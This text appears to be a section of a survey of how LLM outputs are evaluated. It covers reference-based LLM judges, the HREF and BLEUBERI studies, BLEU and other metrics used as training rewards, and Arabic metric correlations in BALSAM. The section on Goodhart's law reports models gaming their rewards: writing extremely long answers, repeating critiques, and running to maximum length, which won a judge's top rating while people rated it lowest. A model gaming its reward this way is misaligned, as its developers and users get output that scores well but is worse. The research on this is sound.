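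Current LLM judges are very good at grading short answers when they have a reference. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten reasoning models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, grade a response to each of 600 very hard questions against a verified answer. On average, the judges classified 96.5% of the responses correctly. This figure is somewhat inflated because the researchers treated the judges' own verdict as correct wherever at least 90% of the setups agreed. The share of errors that were too lenient differed by up to 56 percentage points between models.

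Vaugrante and Hagendorff always supplied the reference answer, so their study can't show how well the newest models would do without it. On the short tasks of the Linköping study, these models would probably need it less than GPT-4 did, because they can solve most of those tasks themselves. The value of a reference is harder to predict for long answers, because it is only one of many good answers and its value depends on who wrote it and how the judge uses it.

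## Choosing between two responses with a human-written reference: HREF

Most comparisons in the Linköping study were between responses to different instructions. *HREF* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) instead tested how often a method picks the response people prefer when two models answer the same instruction. It also provided a human-written answer to each instruction as the reference. ROUGE agreed with people slightly more often than GPT-4 did without a reference. ROUGE came close to human agreement on closed questions but was barely better than guessing on brainstorming. *HREF* didn't test BLEU, BERTScore or BLEURT.

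### The pairs and the annotators

The test set has 438 instructions in 11 categories. Eight categories, such as brainstorming and rewriting, come from No Robots, a collection of human-written instructions and answers. Experts wrote the instructions and answers for the other three, which involve scientific texts.

For each instruction, the researchers took responses from four of 32 models and paired each with the response from a fixed baseline model, Llama-3.1-405B, giving 1,752 pairs. Two of the four responses were longer than the baseline's and two were shorter, to prevent length from serving as a proxy for quality.

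Four people judged each pair. They could call it a tie but did so only 4.9% of the time. Unlike the raters in *REFINE-AF* and the Linköping study, they didn't see the reference, so it can't have influenced their choices.

### Leave-one-out agreement

The human agreement rate in HREF is a leave-one-out rate, calculated for each pair as follows:

1. Set aside one of the four annotations.
2. Find the most common choice among the other three. If all three differ (A, B and a tie), pick one of them at random.
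3. Check whether the method made the same choice.
4. Repeat this for each of the four annotations and average the results.

The rate for humans uses the annotation that was set aside in place of the method's choice.

Suppose three annotators prefer response A and one prefers B. Whichever annotation we leave out, most of the remaining three favour A, so a method that picks A scores 100%. The three annotators who chose A also match the majority of the others, but the fourth doesn't, so the human rate is 75%.

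| Annotations | Method that picks A | Method that picks B | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, A, A, A | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| A, A, A, B | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| A, A, B, B | 50% | 50% | 0% |

When four annotators split evenly between responses A and B, humans score zero because each vote is compared with the majority of the other three, which always favours the other response. A method that picks either response still gets 50%.

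### The results

These are the rates over all 1,752 pairs:

| Method | Human agreement rate |
|---|---|
| Always the longer response | 43.1% |
| Random choice | 48.2% |
| Always the shorter response | 53.2% |
| GPT-4 | 59.4% |
| ROUGE | 60.3% |
| Embedding similarity (RoBERTa) | 62.5% |
| GPT-4 with human reference | 62.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 66.2% |
| Humans | 67.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B with human reference | 67.9% |
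| Best method for each category | 69.4% |

ROUGE's 60.3% looks poor on a scale from 0 to 100%, but random choice already gets about half, and people themselves reach only 67%. A simple model shows what the human rate implies. Suppose each annotator independently picks the generally preferred response with a probability of 0.75. The majority of three annotators then picks it with a probability of

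0.75³ + 3 × 0.75² × 0.25 = 0.84

and a fourth annotator agrees with that majority with a probability of

0.75 × 0.84 + 0.25 × 0.16 = 0.67

A method that always picked the generally preferred response would therefore score about 84%. On this model, ROUGE picks it for about 65% of pairs and Llama-3.1-70B with a reference for about 76%. (All these figures are calculated, ignoring ties and assuming that every pair is equally hard.)

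A method can therefore exceed the human rate by following the typical preference more consistently than one annotator does, without judging quality better than people as a group. Llama-3.1-70B also leads humans by only 0.9 points, and the standard error of each rate is probably between 1 and 2 points (estimated from the number of pairs and instructions).

GPT-4's score may be low partly because the judges could answer "tie", which seldom matched the annotators' choice. GPT-4 is also an old judge, so ROUGE's higher score is weak evidence about how current models would compare.

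The study doesn't report how well a rule that always picks the baseline model's response would do, which would be a useful comparison. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a guide to choosing agreement measures, discusses the problem of label imbalance, which may matter here because the baseline is stronger than most of the models it was paired with. On HREF's separate development set, 33 models, largely the same ones, had an average win rate of 29% against the baseline (recalculated), as judged by an automatic method. If people also preferred the baseline about 71% of the time, always picking it would score about 64.5% under the simple model, more than ROUGE or embedding similarity. Part of those two methods' agreement with people may come from telling a strong model from a weak one. Lyu and colleagues released the annotations, so this would be easy to check.

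They repeated the experiment on 1,100 pairs with GPT-4 Turbo as the baseline and found similar trends. But GPT-4 Turbo is also a strong model, so the same question applies.

### The embedding method is not BERTScore

The embedding method labelled "RoBERTa-Large" in the published table takes the cosine similarity of two embeddings, one for each whole text, according to the formula in HREF's appendix. It is easy to mistake for BERTScore, which matches individual tokens, because BERTScore's own software, *PyTorch implementation of BERT score*, uses the same model for English text. The method is closer to SemScore, although SemScore uses a model trained to compare sentences and RoBERTa-Large had no such training.

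The paper doesn't explain how it turns RoBERTa's token embeddings into one embedding for the whole text. That choice clearly affected the results in the SemScore study, so the 62.5% can't be read as a result for BERTScore, or for whole-text embeddings in general.

### Results by category

Results differ greatly between categories, which the overall figures don't show. Closed questions, unlike open ones, come with a text that contains the answer. All figures are percentages.

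| Category | Always shorter | ROUGE | Embedding similarity | Llama-3.1-70B | Llama-3.1-70B with reference | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brainstorming | 43.8 | 52.4 | 48.4 | 65.3 | 62.5 | 62.6 |
| Open questions | 61.6 | 57.3 | 60.5 | 58.5 | 55.3 | 59.5 |
| Closed questions | 65.6 | 70.3 | 68.8 | 64.8 | 73.0 | 71.9 |
| Extraction | 57.6 | 65.0 | 69.9 | 69.7 | 75.6 | 73.8 |
| Generation | 49.0 | 58.0 | 64.1 | 64.1 | 70.3 | 66.3 |
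| Rewriting | 45.5 | 70.4 | 64.8 | 73.4 | 75.4 | 69.9 |
| Summarisation | 56.6 | 55.0 | 61.0 | 68.0 | 66.9 | 63.4 |
| Classification | 52.9 | 50.0 | 61.9 | 66.0 | 68.1 | 69.8 |
| Fact checking | 57.8 | 70.3 | 71.5 | 69.0 | 64.0 | 71.0 |
| Combining several documents | 42.8 | 61.5 | 55.5 | 63.5 | 66.0 | 62.8 |
| Reasoning over numbers | 53.5 | 61.0 | 70.0 | 66.8 | 73.8 | 74.3 |

Brainstorming is the category most like the weekend example, since two good lists of ideas may have nothing in common. ROUGE and embedding similarity were both close to chance there, and even the LLM judge did slightly worse when given the reference. ROUGE did much better on rewriting, probably because a good rewrite keeps many of the original words.

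ROUGE scored 70.3% on closed questions, close to the human rate, but always picking the shorter response scored 65.6%. Some of ROUGE's success may therefore come from penalising responses much longer than the reference. On summarisation, the task Lin designed it for, ROUGE did slightly worse than always picking the shorter response.

ROUGE's 50% on classification is surprising given its good results on bare labels in the Linköping study. If both responses in HREF contained the right label within a longer explanation, ROUGE would mainly have compared the explanations.

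On open questions and fact checking, embedding similarity agreed with human judgements more often than any of the LLM judges did. On open questions, however, always picking the shorter response did even better. On fact checking, embedding similarity led ROUGE by only 1.2 points, which could easily be due to chance.

The random rule shows roughly how noisy the category figures are. Its expected rate is about the same in every category, but it scored 41.1% on closed questions and 54.9% on generation. Its rates have a standard deviation of 3.6 points across the 11 categories (recalculated), so a difference of two or three points between methods in a category isn't enough to show that one is better.

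### Choosing a scorer for each category

Lyu and colleagues combined the methods by using the one with the highest agreement in each category. With Llama-3.1-70B as the judge, this composite method works as follows:

- The judge sees the human reference in seven categories.
- It works without a reference on brainstorming and summarisation.
- Embedding similarity replaces the judge on open questions and fact checking.

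The composites for weaker judges also use ROUGE, for example on closed questions. Lyu and colleagues listed ROUGE as an embedding-based method in the first version of the paper, but the final version groups it with simple rules such as picking the shorter response. This doesn't affect the 69.4%, because ROUGE never had the highest rate when Llama-3.1-70B was the judge.

The 69.4% is probably too high, because HREF chose the methods and measured the composite's agreement on the same pairs. The highest of several noisy figures tends to be high partly by luck. If the three candidates were equally good in every category and each figure had an independent random error with a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest would be 0.85 × 2 = 1.7 points above the true rate on average. That is more than the composite's 1.5-point lead over Llama-3.1-70B with a reference.

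Some of that lead may still be real. The lead comes entirely from the four categories where the composite doesn't use the judge with a reference, and on fact checking the gap is 7.5 points. Choosing the methods on half the instructions and measuring agreement on the other half would give a fairer figure.

A method chosen for its agreement on single pairs can also fail to separate models, as the composite does on open questions. Lyu and colleagues used it to compare 37 models with the baseline, Llama-3.1-405B, on 4,258 new instructions. On open questions, where embedding similarity determines the winner, the ten models with the highest overall scores had an average win rate of 70%, and the ten with the lowest had 68% (recalculated). GPT4All-13B-snoozy, an old model with an overall win rate of 9.9%, won on 90.2% of the open questions. There are no human ratings to check this against, but such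 a weak model is unlikely to be that much better than the baseline. The old models probably win so often because their answers are short, like the human-written references.

### Human-written or model-written references

Adding the human reference raised agreement by 3.2 points for GPT-4, 1.6 for GPT-4 Turbo and 1.7 for Llama-3.1-70B, but lowered it by 1.9 for a much smaller Llama model. Lyu and colleagues suggest that a judge needs a certain level of ability to use a reference properly. For Llama-3.1-70B, the gain was largest on closed questions (8.2 points) and reasoning over numbers (7.0), where the reference helps to check facts.

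The wording of the prompt mattered at least as much. In a separate comparison of prompts, Llama-3.1-70B with a reference had an agreement rate of 68.4% when its prompt contained the annotators' guidelines and examples, and 65.6% without the examples.

HREF then replaced the human references with answers by GPT-4 Turbo. All the LLM judges agreed with people less often after the change, but ROUGE and embedding similarity agreed more often. HREF's explanation is that models' responses resemble each other in syntax and style more than they resemble human writing, which probably biases the simpler methods.

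This explanation is incomplete, because a shared style would raise the scores of both responses in a pair. A model-written reference may remove a difference in style that had obscured differences in content. Or GPT-4 Turbo's answers may resemble those of other strong models, which people tend to prefer anyway. The same may be true of the GPT-4 references in riSum. BLEUBERI tests model-written references with BLEU.

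Lyu and colleagues also had the judges compare the models' responses with the human-written ones, and every judge strongly preferred the models'. The researchers suspect that the judges favour the models' style and overlook qualities such as correctness. But no annotators made the same comparison, so the judges may have been right.

Shi and colleagues later tested 11 open judges on 355 of the HREF pairs, from five categories, with references written by GPT-4o instead of people. With HREF's prompt, the judges agreed with the human preference 77.3% of the time without a reference and 79.2% with one. Agreement reached 82.7% with a prompt that explained how to use the reference. These rates aren't comparable with HREF's own, partly because the researchers left out brainstorming and open questions, which they considered too subjective.

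When GPT-4o judged the same pairs using its own answers as references, agreement rose from 85.3% to 88.8% with HREF's prompts but fell from 92.8% to 90.7% with the researchers' own prompts.

The evidence that human references help such strong judges is weak. In a test on another dataset, which has 319 deliberately misleading pairs, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 86.8% to 88.4%, or by about five pairs, after an expert rewrote 23 of its references. All 23 came from pairs that GPT-4o had judged wrongly, so its accuracy could hardly have fallen.

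## BLEU with model-written references: the BLEUBERI study

*BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim et al., 2025) tested BLEU on the same kind of choice between two responses as HREF, but with references written by language models. With five of these references, BLEU agreed with human preferences 74.2% of the time. Two reward models, which are language models trained on human preferences to score responses, did only a few percentage points better. The researchers then used BLEU scores to train language models, which is a harder test because a model can learn to raise its score without improving its answers.

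### The pairs and the ties

The pairs come from Chatbot Arena, a website where people enter a request, read responses from two models and vote for the better one. Each pair has only one vote, so the metrics' agreement with people can't be compared with how often people agree with each other.

Chang and colleagues removed all pairs that the user had called a tie and those in which the instruction or a response was shorter than 10 words or longer than 512 tokens. They drew 1,000 of the remaining pairs, dropped 100 that fitted none of their task categories, and asked nine models to write a reference for each instruction. Some models refused some requests, which left 889 pairs.

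Without ties, a random choice is right half the time. Removing them also makes the task easier, because it leaves only the pairs where the user saw a difference. The rates below therefore aren't comparable with those in HREF.

| Method | Agreement with users |
|---|---|
| BLEU, reference by Qwen2.5-0.5B | 60.9% |
| Always the longer response | 65.1% |
| BLEU, reference by Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.5% |
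| BLEU, reference by Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o | over 72% |
| BLEU, five references | 74.2% |
| Smaller reward model (8 billion parameters) | 76.7% |
| Larger reward model (27 billion parameters) | 77.6% |

The paper's introduction gives 75.6% for the larger reward model instead of 77.6% and doesn't explain the difference, so BLEU is either 1.4 or 3.4 points behind it. The larger gap is about 30 pairs. By McNemar's test, it would be statistically significant if exactly one method was right on fewer than about 234 pairs. The paper doesn't report that number. If the two methods made unrelated errors, it would be about 326, so the gap could be due to chance.

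With one reference written by Claude, ROUGE-L and BERTScore each agreed with users about as often as BLEU did. The study didn't test BLEURT. Averaging BLEU with a reward model's score, after putting both on a common scale, agreed with users more often than either did alone, so the two must make partly different mistakes.

### Better references and more of them

The choice of reference mattered more than the choice of metric. BLEU did worse than always picking the longer response when Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, wrote the references.

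More references give a response more n-grams to match, and the brevity penalty uses the reference closest to it in length. But the study can't separate the effect of the number of references from the effect of their quality. The researchers started with a set of two, from Gemini and DeepSeek-V3, then added o4-mini, Claude and Qwen-Max in that order, so only the sets of four and five included Claude's reference. Five references beat the best single one by about two points at most, or fewer than 20 pairs.

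With a good reference, BLEU can also give a higher score to a response that follows the instruction, even though the instruction isn't an input to BLEU. In one example, the user asked whether some financial advice was fraudulent and requested the answer as a JSON object (a structured data format) with two named fields. Both responses called the advice fraudulent, but the one in the requested format scored 8.7 and the one in ordinary prose scored 2.7, because the reference contained the same field names as the JSON response. This is one chosen example, so it doesn't show how often BLEU gets such cases right.

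The references may also favour responses from strong or related models, as in riSum. Chang and colleagues don't report how often always picking the stronger of the two models would match the users' choices.

### How much of the agreement comes from length?

Users preferred the longer response in 65.1% of pairs, so a metric can do fairly well just by favouring length. BLEU's brevity penalty does this whenever the reference is longer than the responses. Suppose that one response has 100 tokens and the other has 120:

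| Length of reference | Penalty factor, 100 tokens | Penalty factor, 120 tokens | Advantage of the longer response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 tokens | 1.00 | 1.00 | none |
| 160 tokens | 0.55 | 0.72 | 1.3 times |
| 450 tokens | 0.03 | 0.06 | 2.1 times |

(Calculated from the formula for the brevity penalty.)

With the longest reference, the 100-token response would need n-gram precision more than twice as high to win. Claude's references were about 1.6 times as long as the responses, and Gemini's about 4.5 times. This may be why Gemini's references gave lower agreement even though Gemini was one of the strongest models. Chang and colleagues instead suggest that longer texts contain more unmatched n-grams, which drown out the useful ones.

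BLEUBERI also reports a correlation of −0.78 between BLEU's agreement with users and the difference in length between references and responses. If this correlation is across the nine reference models, as it appears to be, its approximate 95% interval is −0.95 to −0.24 (calculated with the Fisher method). Some of the nine also wrote worse references than others, so length may not be the only cause.

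BLEU must still do more than favour long responses. Let s be the share of pairs on which it picks the shorter response, and a the share of those picks that are right. Compared with always picking the longer response, each right pick gains a pair and each wrong one loses a pair:

agreement = 0.651 + s(2a − 1)

For BLEU with five references, s(2a − 1) is 0.091. If BLEU picked the shorter response in 30% of pairs (s = 0.3), it was right in 65% of those pairs (a = 0.65). The paper doesn't report s, but users preferred the shorter response in only 34.9% of all pairs, so a must be at least 57% (calculated). BLEU beat the length rule by 9.1 points, about three quarters of the reward models' gains of 11.6 and 12.5 points.

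Chang and colleagues also separately tested the two parts of BLEU, n-gram precision and the brevity penalty. Neither agreed closely with users. The penalty alone, for example, gives the same score to any two responses that are longer than the reference.

Pairs balanced for length would be a better test. In HREF, which has such pairs, ROUGE did clearly better than chance, while always picking the longer response did worse. A simple check for BLEU would be to report its agreement separately for pairs where users preferred the shorter response.

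### Results by domain

Chang and colleagues repeated the test on 18,219 pairs, using one reference written by Claude for each instruction. They used a small Llama model to sort the instructions into six domains, then compared BLEU and both reward models with the users' votes in each domain.

BLEUBERI states that BLEU "aligns best with reward models" in writing and code. Since the comparison is with users' votes, this seems to mean that BLEU comes closest to matching the reward models' level of agreement with people on those tasks. It doesn't show that BLEU and the reward models pick the same responses. Elsewhere the paper describes BLEU's agreement with people on writing as strong.

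BLEU did poorly on mathematics and reasoning, probably because the same expression can be written in many ways. The researchers add that its tokeniser may do badly with equations and with languages that don't put spaces between words.

The overall agreement rate depends on the mix of domains. Questions make up 44% of the pairs, writing 23%, mathematics and reasoning 17%, and code 12%. Brainstorming, which the study groups with planning, makes up only 2% (all shares calculated from the published counts). The high overall rate is therefore weak evidence of agreement on brainstorming, where ROUGE was close to chance in HREF.

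### BLEU as a training reward

Chang and colleagues next trained three base models with a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each instruction, the model writes eight responses and each receives a reward, here its BLEU score. The method then calculates

advantage = (reward − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

and makes responses with a positive advantage more likely. Only differences between responses to the same instruction count, so item-level agreement is what matters. Rewards of 0.04, 0.05 and 0.06 have the same effect as 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. On an open-ended instruction where no response resembles the reference, tiny and possibly accidental differences in BLEU therefore carry full weight.

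The training data were the 5,000 instructions, out of 50,000, for which the untrained model's responses had the lowest BLEU scores. People wrote 45.2% of the references for all 50,000, and language models wrote most of the rest. The researchers compared BLEU with the smaller reward model and with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce the references word by word.

The table gives average scores on four benchmarks, with GPT-4.1 mini as the judge. The Llama model had some supervised fine-tuning before these experiments.

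| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| Supervised, one pass through the data | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| Supervised, 1,250 steps | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |
| GRPO with reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| GRPO with BLEU | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| Developer's own instruction-trained version | 51.2 | 39.6 | 40.1 |

BLEU improved all three models. The reward model did better on both Qwen models, with a clear lead on the smaller one, and BLEU did slightly better on Llama.

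The comparison with supervised fine-tuning depends on training length. GRPO took 1,250 steps, about eight times as many as one supervised pass through the same data. When supervised fine-tuning ran for as many steps, it beat GRPO with a BLEU reward on both Qwen models and came within 0.1 points of it on Llama. The researchers note that no comparison between the two methods is entirely fair, but these results give little reason to think that training with a BLEU reward makes better use of the references than imitating them does.

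The choice of training instructions also mattered. In a smaller experiment with Qwen2.5-7B and 1,000 instructions, training with BLEU on the hardest instructions gave an average score of 45.3, compared with 40.7 for random instructions and 33.4 for the easiest. The untrained model averaged 34.3, so the version trained on the easiest instructions did slightly worse, although Chang and colleagues write that every version improved on the untrained model.

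BLEU is much faster to compute than a reward model's score. The fastest BLEU software took 0.0008 seconds per example, compared with 0.0393 for the smaller reward model. But most of the time in this kind of training goes into generating responses. *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a later study, measured 122 seconds per training step with BLEU and 132 with a reward model.

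### Does agreement with people predict a good reward?

Agreement with people on pairs turned out to be a poor guide to how well a reward works in training. Chang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on the 1,000 hardest instructions with different references and rewards:

| Reward | References | Average on four benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | original dataset | 45.3 |
| BLEU | five sources | 44.2 |
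| BERTScore | five sources | 44.2 |
| Smaller reward model | none | 44.1 |
| BLEU and reward model combined | original dataset | 43.9 |
| BLEU | o4-mini | 42.9 |
| BLEU | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 42.4 |
| BLEU | Llama-3.1-8B | 41.9 |
| BLEU and ROUGE-L combined | five sources | 41.6 |
| BLEU | DeepSeek-V3 | 41.2 |
| BLEU | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.6 |

Combining BLEU with a reward model increased agreement with users but did not help in training. References written by Claude were hardly better than those written by a small Llama model.

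Across the five models that wrote references, the correlation between BLEU's agreement with users and the result of training was 0.34. Chang and colleagues call this "moderately strong", but with only five models, the approximate 95% interval (Fisher method) runs from −0.77 to 0.94, so the true correlation could be negative.

Training with Gemini's references produced almost no improvement. The references averaged 670 tokens, but the model could write at most 512 during training. Most of its responses were therefore short enough to incur BLEU's brevity penalty, and the reward may mainly have taught it to write longer responses.

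### What people thought of the trained models

Two annotators compared responses to 120 instructions, written by two versions of Qwen2.5-7B, one trained with BLEU and the other with a reward model. They didn't know which model had written which response. Both had co-authored the paper, but they hadn't set up the comparison or seen any responses beforehand.

In the BLEUBERI study, one annotator rated the BLEU-trained model's response at least as good as the reward-model version's in 67.5% of comparisons, and the other did so in 52.5%. These rates count every tie in BLEU's favour. The reward-model version won the remaining 39 and 57 comparisons, or 96 of 240. At least one annotator chose a tie on 57 instructions, so the BLEU version won at most 87 comparisons (both totals recalculated). A difference of 96 to 87 is small enough to be chance. The result fits the paper's conclusion that the two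 models are about equally good, but it doesn't show that people preferred the BLEU version.

The annotators also often disagreed. On the 63 instructions where both had a preference, Cohen's kappa was 0.34. With this much noise, a comparison on 120 instructions could easily miss a moderate difference between the models.

The BLEU version did slightly better on an automatic fact check, which extracted individual claims from the responses and searched the web for supporting evidence. On 200 questions that need current knowledge, the search found support for 63.9% of the BLEU version's claims and 56.0% of the reward-model version's. The combined score, which also rewards giving enough supported claims, was almost equal (60.5 and 60.7) because the reward-model version made more claims. On two sets of questions that need long answers, the BLEU version led by 2.0 and 3.7 points.

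### Later tests of metrics as rewards

Jiang, Wang and colleagues, most of them at Huawei, trained the same two sizes of Qwen2.5 with BLEU on 10,000 open-ended instructions. GPT-4o mini wrote the references. These are average scores on five instruction-following benchmarks:

| Training | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6 | 11.6 |
| GRPO with random rewards | 11.0 | 12.6 |
| GRPO with BLEU | 23.8 | 31.6 |
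| Supervised, same instructions | 26.7 | 36.3 |
| GRPO with reward model | 28.8 | 37.3 |
| GRPO with the researchers' own reward | 31.1 | 39.8 |

The gain over random rewards confirms that BLEU gives a useful signal, but here BLEU was clearly worse than both a reward model and supervised fine-tuning. This isn't an exact replication, because the researchers chose instructions at random and BLEUBERI worked best on hard ones. They were also comparing BLEU with their own method, which uses a language model to pick out the reference's keywords, then rewards responses that contain them in the right order and have a similar style. They argue that BLEU is a noisy reward because it misses the content people care about.

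Li, Chang and colleagues (2025) found smaller benefits from ROUGE-L and BERTScore in *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*. Yapei Chang, the lead author of BLEUBERI, also worked on this study, which started from models that could already follow instructions. The results below are for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, with ratings from 1 to 5. PrefBERT is the researchers' own metric, a small model trained on human and model ratings to compare a response with a reference.

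| Reward | GPT-4's rating | Human rating | Words per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.59 | 3.21 | 194 |
| ROUGE-L | 3.37 | 3.31 | 182 |
| BERTScore | 3.49 | 3.23 | 180 |
| PrefBERT | 3.98 | 3.36 | 258 |
| Reward model | 3.99 | 2.55 | 710 |

GPT-4 rated the models trained with ROUGE-L and BERTScore below the untrained one, while people rated them slightly above it. The human ratings came from four of the researchers and covered 150 instructions, so the small differences may be due to chance.

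The references are a likely reason for the weak results, since many were casual Reddit answers or output from the old model text-davinci-003. Rewarding a model for resembling a reference helps little when it can already write a better answer. Supervised fine-tuning on the same references lowered GPT-4's rating to 2.59, which supports this explanation.

In a 2026 study, Shi and colleagues found that better references gave better results. They trained two models to imitate answers by DeepSeek-V3. Each model then wrote five responses to every instruction, a metric or judge selected the best and the worst, and further training taught the model to prefer the best. Imitation alone gave Llama-3-8B a length-corrected AlpacaEval score of 53.9. Selecting with ROUGE raised this to 56.4 and selecting with BERTScore to 58.8, much smaller gains than those from an LLM judge with the reference (73.1) or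 a reward model (73.9). The evaluation also used an LLM judge, which may have favoured models trained with similar judges.

Researchers still use these metrics as rewards. For example, *Reward-Decomposed Reinforcement Learning for Immersive Video Role-Playing* (2026) uses BERTScore's F1 to reward open-ended answers.

### When a metric becomes the target

Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, Gehrmann (2025) describes how this affected earlier work on translation and summarisation, where models trained with word-overlap rewards sometimes produced text that scored well but wasn't fluent. Researchers tried to prevent this by combining these rewards with supervised training or other rewards.

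Rewards based on recall are especially easy to exploit. When Jiang, Wang and colleagues rewarded the share of keywords that appeared anywhere in a response, their model wrote extremely long answers and its average score fell from 31.1 to 17.8. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports the same problem in a model trained to write critiques like those of human reviewers. Rewarding recall made it write too many critiques, and its benchmark results fell while its reward rose. With an F1 reward, it eventually began to repeat critiques.

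BLEU's precision and brevity penalty make exploitation harder, and Chang and colleagues found no clear sign of it. Their BLEU-trained Qwen2.5-7B began 27% of its responses with "Certainly!", but the word occurred in fewer than 1% of the references, so it can't have done much to raise BLEU. The reward model in the study by Li and colleagues was easier to exploit. The model trained with it soon reached the maximum response length, and GPT-4 rated it highest of the five versions, although people rated it lowest.

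Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Adding Chocolate to Mint* that evaluating with a metric related to the one used to choose a system's outputs can be as misleading as reusing the same one. They had a system translate each English sentence into Chinese 20 times and used a metric to choose one translation. Choosing with BLEURT raised the average BLEURT score from 72.9 to 74.3 but lowered BLEU from 44.5 to 39.1. Choosing with COMET, another metric trained on human ratings, changed how COMET's scores related to human ratings of individual translations. The scores of metrics that correlate with the one used for choosing were also too high.

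The 74.2% agreement in BLEUBERI comes from responses by models not trained to raise BLEU, so it may not hold for the models that Chang and colleagues trained with BLEU. They could test this by asking people to choose between two responses from the same trained model and checking how often BLEU scores the preferred response higher.

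## Arabic and specialist tasks: BALSAM and studies of 2026

How well a metric agrees with people depends heavily on the task. In four recent studies, the correlations of BLEU and BERTScore with human judgements ranged from almost zero, on answers to statistics problems, to about 0.7, on German legal essays and short descriptions of car repairs. On an Arabic benchmark the correlations were low, partly because the metrics favoured short answers.

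### Arabic answers in 13 categories

*BALSAM* (Al-Matham, Darwish and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 78 Arabic language tasks. Some of its questions are translated from English datasets, including Natural Instructions, which was also the source of the tasks in the Linköping study.

To check the metrics, the researchers sampled 254 questions from 13 categories, including translation and creative writing. Three people rated the answers of 22 models for correctness on a scale from 0 to 3. A few models didn't complete every category. The table shows Pearson correlations with the three raters' mean score, averaged over the categories. ROUGE here is ROUGE-LSum, a version of ROUGE-L for texts with several lines.

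| Method | Whole response | Extracted answer |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-LSum | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| BLEU | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| BERTScore | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| LLM judge (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | | 0.92 |

Al-Matham and colleagues point out that the judge's correlation of 0.92 is higher than the average correlation between two raters, 0.75. This comparison favours the judge, because its scores were compared with the mean of three ratings, which is less noisy than a single rating. If every pair of raters correlated at 0.75, an equally good fourth rater would be expected to reach 0.75 × √3/√(1 + 2 × 0.75) = 0.82 with the mean of the other three, which is still below the judge's 0.92.

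The metrics' averages combine positive and negative correlations with human judgements. ROUGE's correlation ranged from −0.51 for creative writing to 0.54 for sequence tagging (labelling the parts of a text).

The paper's main text doesn't give the level at which these correlations were calculated, and its tables don't make it clear. Correlating the 21 models' average ROUGE and human scores gives 0.34 for question answering, which matches the published figure, but 0.62 for creative writing, where the published figure is −0.51. Both recalculations leave out one model that skipped several categories. The ROUGE averages cover the whole test set and the human averages only a sample, but this difference alone is unlikely to reverse the sign.

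Outliers also affect the model averages. Across all categories except translation, the 21 models' average ROUGE scores have a correlation of 0.55 with their average human scores. Without DBRX-instruct and Mistral Large, which did badly on both, the correlation is −0.25 (both correlations are recalculated). ROUGE therefore separated these two models from the rest but did not help rank the other 19.

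### Why a terse model came first

SILMA-9B, a small model, had the highest average ROUGE score on tasks other than translation, but 17 models had higher human ratings. Al-Matham and colleagues read a sample of the outputs and found that SILMA-9B usually gave brief answers, while the other models wrote much more.

In one example, the correct answer was "Paris". SILMA-9B gave just that word, while other models wrote 25 words or more. A correct 25-word response that contains the word once has a recall of 1 but a precision of 1/25, so its ROUGE-L F1 is 0.08, while the equally correct one-word response scores 1.

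The effect was very large in program execution, where the model has to carry out a set of instructions. Jais, an Arabic-centred model, averaged a ROUGE score of 0.89 there and GPT-4o averaged 0.21, yet people rated GPT-4o slightly higher (2.30 against 2.17).

Without smoothing, BLEU gives even a perfect one- or two-word answer a score of 0, because the answer contains no runs of three or four words.

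### Arabic word forms

Arabic attaches "the" to the noun, so "book" is *kitab* and "the book" is the single word *al-kitab*. BLEU and ROUGE treat these as different words, so a response with *al-kitab* gets no credit for that word if the reference has *kitab*. In English, "book" would still match. Arabic also attaches some prepositions, conjunctions and pronouns to words, which creates many more forms that don't match exactly.

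Splitting off these attached parts before scoring would recover some of the matches. BERTScore doesn't need exact matches, which may be why its average was a little higher, but it was still only 0.18, so word forms can't be the whole problem. In the Linköping study, ROUGE-L also agreed less with human judgements on short answers in Swedish than in English.

### Extracting the answer before scoring

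Al-Matham and colleagues then had Gemini 2.5 Flash extract a concise answer from each response and ran the metrics on the extracts. This raised ROUGE's average correlation by 0.22, BERTScore's by 0.16 and BLEU's by 0.05. The effect varied widely by category:

| Category | ROUGE, whole response | ROUGE, extracted answer | BERTScore, whole response | BERTScore, extracted answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
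| Question answering | 0.34 | 0.81 | 0.41 | 0.85 |
| Program execution | −0.15 | 0.72 | −0.24 | −0.03 |
| Translation | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.39 | 0.83 |
| Reading comprehension | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.27 |
| Creative writing | −0.51 | −0.48 | −0.63 | −0.39 |
| Sequence tagging | 0.54 | −0.24 | 0.69 | 0.18 |
| Summarisation | −0.39 | −0.75 | 0.09 | −0.60 |

Extraction helped most where a response consists of an answer and an explanation. A story or a summary contains no shorter answer to extract, so extraction may remove part of what people rated. Extraction did not make ROUGE useful for creative writing, the category closest to open-ended instructions.

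Extraction also removes much of a metric's cost advantage, because a language model has to process every response first. The same model could score the answer instead, and in this study its scores agreed far better with human judgements. The researchers dropped all three metrics from the benchmark and now rely on the judge.

### Wordy answers to factual questions

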